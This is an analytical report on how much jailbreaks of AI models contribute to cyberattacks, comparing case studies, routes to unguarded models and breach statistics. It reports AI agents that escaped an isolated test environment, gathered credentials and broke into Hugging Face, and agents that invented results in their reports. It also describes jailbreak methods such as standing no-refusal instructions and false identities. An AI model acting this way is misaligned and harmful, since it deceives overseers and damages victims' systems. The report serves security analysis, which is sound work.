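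The transcripts showed the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of accounts. In its own reports, the agent also claimed access to subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear's post does not say whether any victim confirmed these claims, how much data left the network, or whether the agent broke into all 13 organisations. Agents sometimes invent results, so the access to patient records is best treated as unverified until a victim or regulator confirms it.

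Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts, but this doesn't prove that the jailbreak was responsible. The DeepSeek model that Yu and colleagues used seldom refused such work even without one. The length of the instructions suggests that somebody thought they were needed, though people also copy and add to such instructions without checking which parts matter. Settling the question would require giving the model the same tasks without the jailbreak and counting the refusals. The attack did depend on the victims' neglect. The agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, and got further using two others that had been public since 2020 and 2013.

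### BabidiGhost

ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises a 20 November account by the threat intelligence company SOCRadar, based on a server with an exposed home folder. The attacker, a French-speaking criminal whom SOCRadar named BabidiGhost, had trouble finding his own output files. Over nine days he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to a Hermes agent, which turned them into 5,779 requests to its model. The agent wrote the scanning tools, the exploits and the programs that copied the data out.

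The attacker got past the safeguards with standing instructions not to refuse and a program that handled refusals automatically. The model still refused 41 requests, or 0.7% of the total. This is one of the few logs with both the number of requests and the number of refusals, but because the jailbreak was running, it doesn't show how often the model would have refused without one.

The agent went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar studied 14 of them closely and found that the attacker had breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four and only scouted five. He stole an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from 13 town halls. Ordinary defences, such as login codes from a second device and limits on which computers could connect, stopped him elsewhere.

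SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports that the agent took over 1,093 servers in four weeks. The servers ran Metabase, a program that companies use to look at their own databases. On 14 November the agent lost the key that gave it access to its model, but this did little to hinder the attacker, who was still giving orders on 25 November. SOCRadar at first believed that the loss had ended the operation. It published the new report a week after its first account, having examined the server on which the agent had actually been running.

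ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) adds that the agent hijacked about 5.5% of the 19,979 Metabase servers it tried. It also took control of the videoconferencing equipment of a United Nations office in Kenya and of all the user accounts at a French local government body. The attacker delivered 7,647 emails about a fake tax fine in Belgium and captured at least seven payment cards. The recorded bill for the model, again from DeepSeek, was about $27, or at most about two and a half cents per hijacked Metabase server.

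SOCRadar caught the agent inventing results at least once, so it counted only damage it had evidence for. This makes its figures more reliable than the agent's own reports in Operation Snowball, though evidence on an attacker's server is not the same as confirmation from victims. An attacker who took over a server also may not have copied everything on it.

BabidiGhost is probably the strongest case here for the danger of jailbreaking. The attacker had little skill, the damage was wide, and he wrote software to overcome refusals, which suggests that the model had been refusing him. He would probably have achieved much less with a model that reliably refused. But he used only known flaws, and public tools existed for breaking into unpatched Metabase servers. The jailbroken agent made up for skill he lacked, and a more competent criminal could have done much of this with ordinary scripts.

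SOCRadar's first account also described BabidiGhost as the second operator it had seen using the same agent, model and jailbreak, a combination it had documented in September under the name BlackHatSect0r. If the two operators were separate, others were using one group's jailbreak, as the NCSC had forecast, and this jailbreak had known victims, unlike Trim's attack tool. However, SOCRadar's later account lists BlackHatSect0r as one of BabidiGhost's brands, so it is less clear how many people were involved.

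The evidence of jailbreaking and the evidence of damage are strongest in different cases:

| Case | Main model | Sign of a jailbreak | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | False identity and split-up tasks | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | An uncensored model | Failed attempt, then a switch of model | Attacker's files, studied by Talos |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek | None reported | Publicly reported breaches, which CrowdStrike matched to the attacker's files |
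| Operation Snowball | DeepSeek | Standing instructions against refusing | Attacker's files, studied by Malbear |
| BabidiGhost | DeepSeek | Standing instructions and automatic handling of refusals | Files from two servers, studied by SOCRadar |

The attack with the best outside confirmation is the only one with no reported jailbreak. This may be a coincidence, since there are so few cases, but it means that nobody can yet point to a large intrusion in which the victim confirms the loss and the transcripts show a jailbreak that the attacker needed.

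### How many attacks go unseen

The reported cases must be a small part of the total. The best evidence comes from Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines. ARTEX's developer released the tool only in late July 2026, and by early November Censys had detected 1,465 hosts with exposed copies (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). Public accounts had by then tied it to only a few campaigns. One was the attack on the South Korean banks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another, which combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. Microsoft also linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that broke into customers' systems at a cloud backup service.

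TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that about 650 of the 1,465 hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves around 815 distinct installations. Censys stressed that not every copy was malicious. It found 155 hosts also running at least one other tool common in attacks, though honest security testers use some of those tools too. But Censys thought the true number of installations was probably higher, because ARTEX doesn't normally need to be visible from the internet.

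The same data give a rough idea of how much researchers miss when they rely on exposed files. Censys found 32 openly readable folders on the 1,465 hosts, or about one for every 46. If attackers in general exposed their files at that rate, about 45 operations would stay hidden for every one researchers could find this way. Counting the 815 distinct installations instead would lower this to about 24. Neither number is a real estimate, because some of the hosts belong to honest testers and a readable folder may contain no conversations. Careful attackers would also expose much less than people who leave their ARTEX console on the open internet.

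Even exposed files can go unnoticed for weeks. Censys later found that the bank attacker's folders had been open since mid-August, about seven weeks before CrowdStrike published its findings and more than a month before the reported breaches. Some attackers will have secured their folders before anyone looked.

Counting headlines can also inflate the total, since the same attacker could easily appear three or four times. A single CrowdStrike investigation of the bank intrusions led to at least five articles, and Talos included cases that others had already published, such as Hephaestus. Security companies also use different names for the same group.

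These logs and reports are not enough to estimate how fast jailbreak-enabled attacks are growing. Reports of intrusions by AI agents became much more frequent in the second half of 2026, and the quick spread of ARTEX suggests that the intrusions themselves also increased. But the number of ARTEX installations doesn't measure how many jailbreaks occurred, and some of the new cases were found because security companies now routinely search for exposed folders. Coding agents that save detailed logs also became common only in 2025, so an attacker who jailbroke a chatbot in 2023 would have left much less evidence.

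## Whether attackers need jailbreaks at all

An attacker who used a jailbreak may not have needed one. The criminal who targeted apps inside Telegram failed to jailbreak one model, switched to an uncensored one and carried on. How much jailbreaking matters therefore depends on how much AI-enabled attack activity would remain if every jailbreak stopped working.

Let *j* be the share of that activity that depends on a jailbreak, and *s* the share of the jailbreak-dependent part that attackers could continue by other means. Then

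remaining activity = 1 − j × (1 − s)

Suppose *j* is 40%. If attackers could replace 90% of what they lost (*s* = 90%), 96% of the activity would remain. If they could replace only 25%, 70% would remain. These numbers are invented because neither share has been measured well. Providers could estimate part of *j* from their own records, but they seldom report how many banned users got past a refusal. There is more evidence about *s*. The formula counts a scan for weak passwords the same as the discovery of an unknown flaw, so even a 4% loss could include some of the most dangerous work.

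### Four routes to a model's help

Attackers can jailbreak a frontier model (one of the most capable available), ask it only for things it allows, run an open-weight or uncensored model, or use someone else's access.

| Route | Capability | Cost | Traceability | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded frontier model with a jailbreak | Highest, if the jailbreak gets past every layer | Normal price, plus lost accounts and time | The provider has the conversation | High to find a jailbreak, low to copy one that still works |
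| Same model with dual-use requests | High for programming and finding flaws, lower for complete attacks | Normal price | The provider has the conversation, but little in it looks suspicious | Enough to plan the attack and assemble the pieces |
| Open-weight or uncensored model | Some months behind | Free to download, but the strongest models need expensive machines | No provider record if the attacker runs it privately | Some to set it up, little to get it to comply |
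| Stolen access | That of the stolen model | Low for the attacker, because the victim pays | Provider's records point to the victim | Enough to find or buy access, and a jailbreak if the model is guarded |

The usual argument that jailbreaking matters little is that attackers can use open-weight models instead. In *Jailbreaking*, an article for the AI security company Blue41, Van hamme argues that attackers choose whatever is easiest. A jailbreak has to keep up with the provider's defences, whereas someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model only has to do it once. Removing them would work even if jailbreaks didn't exist, because it changes the model itself and doesn't depend on clever input. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* likewise says that attackers "don't even need to jailbreak anything."

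Private models also leave investigators with less evidence. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. When the Iranian group Muddy Water asked Gemini for help, the group revealed the address of its control server to Google. It would have revealed nothing by using a model on its own machine. Better safeguards on commercial models could therefore push some attackers to private models that nobody monitors.

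### How far open-weight models trail

Talos says open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap with frontier models, but gives no figures. It is also discussing defenders' work, such as analysing malware, and a model could be good at that but poor at a long break-in. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were some months behind the best guarded ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the hacking tasks models can complete double in length every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of what such a lag means. If open-weight models improve at the same pace but trail by *L* months, the tasks they can complete are shorter by a factor of

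2^(−L/4.7)

For a three-month lag this is about 64%, and for a six-month lag about 41%. The open model would match today's guarded model after *L* months, but the guarded model would have improved by then. So a perfect safeguard would delay attackers' access to each new ability, but would not block abilities that open models already have.

A modest lead can matter a lot for a particular task. For example, Mythos 5.1 wrote nearly twice as many complete Firefox exploits as Opus 5.

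The lead over the models attackers run may also be larger than the lead over the best open model. Talos names Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as one attackers can simply use. But the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had not recorded any incidents involving Kimi K3, and it believes the model costs too much for hackers to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that hackers prefer DeepSeek, which is weaker but cheap and has few safeguards against hacking.

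A weaker model is often enough. BabidiGhost used DeepSeek to take over more than a thousand servers through known flaws, but another attacker got much less from the same model. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, recounts a Unit 42 investigation of a man in Zhuhai, China, who connected DeepSeek to a Hermes agent. The agent searched for serious known flaws and tried to exploit three of them by itself. All three attempts failed because the targets required a login or had automatic login switched off. In the one confirmed data theft, the attacker exploited a flaw by hand. A frontier model might have failed at the same login pages, so this case is weak evidence about the gap between models.

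It is also unclear whether safeguards drove this attacker to DeepSeek. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary, says that Western AI platforms refused the offensive tasks. But Poireault's article describes only light use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Unit 42 thought was consistent with comparing products.

### Did attacks double after hackers adopted DeepSeek?

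In August 2026, TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. If the report is right and AI caused the rise, weakly guarded models are already enough to increase state hacking a great deal.

TeamT5 has good evidence that these groups use AI. It obtained scripts and logs from their operations, although it couldn't always tell which model they had used. One group wrote exploits with DeepSeek. A second used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system, and a third used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes how the China-aligned group Earth Krahang used AI to improve a published exploit so that it could scan for vulnerable websites on a large scale.

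The doubling is much harder to assess. Bloomberg's story gives no number of attacks, no starting date and no definition of an attack, so the figure could include scans and failed attempts as well as break-ins. The story also compares the groups only with their own past activity. Groups that were already expanding may have been the first to adopt AI, and new orders from Beijing, more staff or better detection by TeamT5 could also have raised the count.

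Other companies' counts rose more slowly. NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that China-linked groups' targeted intrusions rose by 38% in 2025. NSFOCUS's *2025 APT Annual Landscape Report* (2026) counted 308 incidents worldwide that year involving advanced persistent threats (skilled and usually state-backed attackers), only 4% more than in 2024. At CrowdStrike's rate, attacks would take a little over two years to double, so TeamT5's figure would be startling if it covered a single year, but not if it covered a long period.

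Even groups with easy access to DeepSeek sometimes used American models. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said Western models were "highly sought-after" but took much more effort to get around. After breaking into a Taiwanese technology company, a group called Slime22 posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code to help it move to other machines. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese seller of hacking software, with about ten employees, had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank to help build a module for decrypting Signal messages copied from a think tank employee. Nothing in the account suggests that ChatGPT refused, so the request may have been dual-use.

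### Hijacking other people's models

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent that looks for models left open to the internet and uses them to plan attacks on other victims (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The model's owner pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous and avoids account bans.

Symantec found the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected system. The operators took the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions, with definitions of about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning for targets, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency miners. The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, but no one has counted how many an agent took. Symantec never ran the tools, so it knows what the operators wanted the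 agent to do, but not whether the agent worked or harmed anyone.

The honeypot also recorded more than 127,000 outside requests. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that most of these were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed files. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, gives a better idea of how many visitors want to use a model. Over four weeks, 14 decoys run by the fraud-detection company Vectoral received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only checked what was there, for example by asking which models were available. Requests for a model to generate something came from only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, and some of those users may just have wanted free computing.

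Other evidence suggests that the practice is real but doesn't show how common it is. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the company's decoys caught attackers using exposed models to run hacking agents against live targets. Criminals also trade in access to models. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* links one hijacking campaign to a marketplace called silver.inc, and Trellix describes underground markets for stolen keys to AI services. Lenhard describes another supply chain that resells American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

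Stolen access does not remove the need for a jailbreak, though. The instructions that Symantec captured included a jailbreak that told the model that collecting passwords and keys was ordinary development work and treated any refusal as a betrayal. Symantec concluded that attackers were building AI into their tools instead of trying to trick public chatbots, but this agent's operators were prepared to do both. If jailbreaks stopped working, someone with a stolen Claude account could use the model freely and anonymously, but it would still refuse forbidden requests, and only hijacked models with weak safeguards or none would comply.

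### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence of what a frontier model can do with its safeguards off comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explains that, to find out the most the models could do, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products. The models worked in an isolated environment, where they could install software packages but were not supposed to reach the internet.

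From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to get out. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production workers, the units that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, although earlier alerts had shown agents misusing the same package service.

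This was not a jailbreak and should not be counted as one. Nobody tricked the models past their safeguards, because OpenAI had already removed or weakened those safeguards, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The case is still relevant to how useful a complete jailbreak of a frontier model might be to an attacker.

The incident probably overstates the value of a jailbreak to attackers for now. The unreleased research model did most of the work, and the public had no access to it, so attackers could not have jailbroken it. The models also needed a great deal of computing power just to reach the internet, and a criminal would have to buy or steal that power. A jailbreak that defeats refusals may also leave the filters and monitoring in place. OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is plausible because the agents were not discreet,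 but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

### What attackers would lose

Most of the attack activity in the detailed logs would probably have happened even if jailbreaks hadn't worked. The attacker on the South Korean banks might not have been affected, since no one has reported a jailbreak in that case. BabidiGhost and the operators of Operation Snowball jailbroke DeepSeek's open models, but they could have looked for an altered copy or another open model that didn't refuse. A skilled operator would have lost little time doing this, though an unskilled one like BabidiGhost might have been stuck until someone sold him a ready-made replacement.

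GTG-1002 and Slime22 would have lost more, because they got Claude to do their work by lying to it. How much weaker models or more people would have slowed them depends on the task. The switch might not have slowed them much in moving around a network that other tools had already given them access to.

One objection to Van hamme's argument is that jailbreaks matter most where guarded models can do something the substitutes can't, such as finding previously unknown flaws. Van hamme largely accepts this, calling the article's conclusion temporary and expecting the risk to grow as models become more capable and act more independently. Van hamme's other reason for calm, that a jailbroken model reveals little beyond what is in textbooks and search engines, is already outdated, because a model running as an agent can scan a network itself instead of only explaining how.

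Attackers' choices give some support to this reply. Axios reports that the hackers in the Talos logs relied mostly on closed models, which only their makers can run or license. If free models were just as good, it would be odd for so many people to keep trying to persuade Claude to help. But Talos studied machines running commercial coding tools, so it was likely to find people who preferred commercial models. The market for stolen and resold access is better evidence, since people are paying for American models when they could download a Chinese one for free. Convenience may explain part of that demand, because a stolen account works immediately, while a large open model needs expensive hardware.

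### The "safety penalty"

Delaying attackers is useful only if defenders can use the time, and safeguards also hinder defenders. Talos calls this the "safety penalty". If a model refuses to untangle a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do it by hand, possibly while an intruder is still inside the network.

Hugging Face had this problem in July, when its usual cloud model refused to help investigate the break-in and it switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. Cisco Talos says this delayed the response, but not by how long. Hugging Face could switch because hosting open models is its business, and few other organisations could have done so during an attack. Talos also tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers, so a security team can't assume that paying for more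 reasoning will get it past a refusal.

Refusals slowed some of the attackers in Talos's own logs, so its claim that the adversary "pays none of this penalty" goes too far. Attackers can avoid some of the penalty by moving to open models, as Talos says, but defenders can do the same. Talos recommends that defenders run a model themselves, rent machines to run it on, or automatically send refused requests to a smaller unrestricted model. It also suggests that companies in the same industry could share one.

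All of this advice depends on open-weight models being good enough. If they are, a prepared defender who meets a refusal loses little more than the time it takes to switch models, and safeguards on frontier models do little to hold back attackers. If they aren't, refusals deprive both attackers and defenders of something valuable. So Talos can't easily argue both that open models have nearly caught up and that guarded models' refusals seriously handicap defenders, unless it means defenders who haven't prepared.

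Verified access could ease the conflict, but it works best when organisations apply early. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in.

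## What breach, fraud and vulnerability statistics show

If jailbreaks give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere, the extra damage should eventually show up in the totals for breaches, fraud and exploited software flaws. Many of these totals have risen since 2022, but some were rising quickly before ChatGPT existed.

### How breaches begin

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, an American telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins, supplied the data. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. The previous year's report had 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International. Verizon had since added contributors and was collecting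 more data in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, so the increase doesn't measure growth in crime.

In Verizon's data, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with phishing stayed at 16%. The share that began with stolen or guessed passwords fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, the attacker persuades a victim with an invented story, often by phone. Without that change, the password figure would have been 16%. Attackers also use passwords after they get in, and 39% of breaches involved password abuse at some stage.

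The rise in exploited flaws could have happened without AI, because organisations had more flaws to fix and took longer to fix them. Verizon found that in 2025 the typical organisation had 16 flaws to fix that attackers were known to be exploiting, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), also says that AI is shrinking the time attackers need to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours". But the breach data stop in October 2025, before the strongest current models existed.

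Verizon's section on attackers' use of AI relies on Anthropic's records of banned accounts, in which phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network. Yet phishing's share of breaches "has barely moved" in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write fluent English without making their attacks succeed more often. This fits the university trial, in which fluent generic emails did no better than ordinary ones. Verizon doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where AI may have helped attackers more.

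The banned users mostly wanted help with familiar methods. Verizon found that 55 known pieces of malware or hacking tools already used the typical method. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a method that at most one known piece of malware or hacking tool used. This suggests that in 2025 AI mainly made existing kinds of attack easier, though that can still let attackers reach more victims.

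### Ransomware

Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon analyzed, up from 44% a year earlier and about a quarter in its 2022 report. Some of the latest rise may come from Verizon's bulk collection of incident data, which also covers ransomware gangs. The share of victims who refused to pay rose from 65% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875.

Many published ransomware counts rely on websites where gangs name victims to pressure them. Verizon compared these lists with payments to the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, the number of confirmed payments was only about 9% of the number of victims named. Verizon suspects that gangs invent many victims or recycle old ones, although some victims who pay quickly are never listed. A rise in named victims may therefore partly reflect more invented or recycled entries.

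Estimates of the damage differ even more. The FBI put ransomware losses in 2025 at $32.3 million, according to ScamVerify, an anti-scam company. Verizon cites an estimate of £300 million for a single attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer. The FBI's figure covers only victims who reported to it and generally leaves out lost business, which made up most of the retailer's loss.

### What victims report to the FBI

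The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from the public, mostly about fraud. Reported losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). They were $4.2 billion in 2020, according to CyberScoop, and $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the FBI's report for that year. Losses grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Nearly all of the faster growth came before ChatGPT's release. AI may still have contributed since then, because losses might have levelled off without it.

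Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 300,000 in 2022 to 191,561 in 2025, even though the 2025 figure also includes spoofing (faking the sender's identity). This is weak evidence that phishing has declined, because people can only report a phishing email if they recognise it. More convincing emails could therefore reduce complaints.

The FBI's report on 2025 was its first with a separate section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. There is no earlier count for comparison.

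SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which is probably right because many victims can't tell that a scammer used AI. But the figure covers complaints that contained references to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it could include losses from a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the 2025 cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, and of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation started with the FBI's data and adjusted it for unreported crime, so its estimate isn't independent evidence of how much fraud involves AI.

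### The surge in recorded flaws

The steepest rise is in publicly recorded software flaws, each of which gets an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 24,647 in 2022, 47,801 in 2025 and 106,057 in the first eleven months of 2026. According to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security company VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed a forecast of roughly 66,000, already more than 46% above the original forecast.

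VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the surge. Epoch AI notes that a change in reporting also raised the totals for 2024 and 2025, because the Linux project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and then recorded thousands of bug fixes.

A CVE records a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Much of the increase in CVEs comes from researchers and companies checking code, often to get flaws fixed. The number of flaws that attackers have exploited is a closer measure of harm, and it has risen much more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, up 10% on the previous six months. The number of published flaws rose by 45%.

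Dividing the newly exploited flaws by the newly published ones gives the widely quoted share of 1.4%. A steady share can sound reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is still a doubled number:

1.4% × 50,000 = 700

1.4% × 100,000 = 1,400

The share has fallen over the past year, though. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in all of 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), so 1,400 in 2026 would be a rise of 58% despite the lower share.

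It isn't clear that the number of exploited flaws has reached 1,400. It was 495 at the end of June, so reaching 1,400 by mid-November would take about 900 more in four and a half months, a sharp acceleration. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in November. If VulnCheck had recalculated that share, the acceleration happened, but it may have been repeating its mid-year figure, in which case nobody has yet measured an acceleration.

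The exploited flaws can be of any age, so the 1.4% is also not the chance that a newly published flaw will be exploited. CyberScoop reports that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only 422 of the flaws published that year, fewer than half of the 884. The US government's official list of exploited flaws is narrower still. It grew by 241 flaws in 2025, compared with 186 in 2024, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat*.

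The latest figures may understate exploitation because evidence of it takes time to appear. For flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026, the median time between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days. About 46% of the flaws published in the first eleven months of 2026 were published in September, October and November, so attackers have had little time to exploit them and researchers have had even less time to notice.

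Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. This is good evidence against a sudden jump in early exploitation up to June, but Anthropic didn't release Fable 5 until that month, and the number of published flaws rose most steeply after that.

Google reports that the number of exploitations grew by almost 100%, much more than VulnCheck's 10%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The two companies may have counted different things over different periods, so both figures could be right, but it is risky to rely on VulnCheck's alone.

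VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%. VulnCheck calls this a strong signal that AI-assisted discovery has not led to a wave of AI-driven attacks, but that inference is shaky because attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to credit the model in a public database, and they can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found. BabidiGhost's agent took over more than a thousand servers without needing a new flaw.

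Counting published exploit code wouldn't solve the problem. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-publicised flaws, and that many online projects presented as exploits contain no exploit code.

### Why no series records jailbreaks

Victims rarely learn how an attacker prepared, so the statistics classify attacks by what victims can see, such as how the attacker got in or what was lost. Verizon counts a breach that began with a phishing email as phishing, whether or not a jailbroken chatbot wrote the email.

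| What the series counts | Trend | Where a jailbreak-enabled attack would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon: confirmed disclosures of data | Exploited flaws up from 20% to 31% of breaches in a year, phishing flat at 16% | Under the way the attacker got in |
| FBI: losses that victims report | $10.3 billion in 2022, $20.9 billion in 2025 | Under the type of fraud or attack |
| FBI: complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 in 2025, no earlier count | Here only if the victim mentioned AI |
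| CVE records: published software flaws | 24,647 in 2022, 106,057 in January to November 2026 | Nowhere, since these are flaws and not attacks |
| VulnCheck: flaws with first evidence of exploitation | 884 in 2025, 495 in the first half of 2026 | As an exploited flaw, however the attacker wrote the exploit |

A fairly large effect could easily go unnoticed in these totals. Suppose jailbreaks caused $500 million of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and none the year before. Without that $500 million, reported losses would have grown by 23% instead of 26%. Nobody can predict fraud losses accurately enough to attribute that difference to jailbreaks.

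Defenders also use AI, which makes the effect even harder to isolate. If AI helps criminals find more flaws and helps companies fix them sooner, the number of breaches could stay flat even if both effects are large. Researchers use the same models to look for flaws, which raises the CVE count without any crime.

In principle, researchers could check whether attacks rise or fall when safeguards suddenly change. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, so attacks that depended on jailbreaking it should have stopped or moved to other models. But annual figures would not show such a short dip, and investigators often date an intrusion only roughly. Researchers could learn more by matching providers' records of successful jailbreaks to confirmed victims, but providers and investigators would have to share data that they mostly keep private.

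### Old causes are still much larger

The familiar causes of breaches are much easier to find in the data than AI is. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a password leak or an infection with password-stealing malware within the year. Some of those incidents may have been unrelated to the later attack, but stolen passwords remain a common problem.

Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws for years. Verizon looked at 991 flaws from the US government's list that attackers had exploited over the previous 12 months. Nearly half were attacked on an average of 96% of days. Of that group, 80% were in the CVE database before 2024, so many organisations had about two years to install an update.

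Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI. This figure isn't directly comparable with Verizon's 31% for exploited flaws or 39% for password abuse, because it is a share of money lost, while Verizon's figures are shares of breaches. The categories also overlap. If BabidiGhost's takeovers appeared in Verizon's data, they would count as exploited flaws, even though a jailbroken agent performed most of the work.

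Because of this overlap, ordinary defences work whether or not the attacker has a jailbroken model. These include the updates that Operation Snowball's victims had missed and the login codes that helped to stop BabidiGhost.
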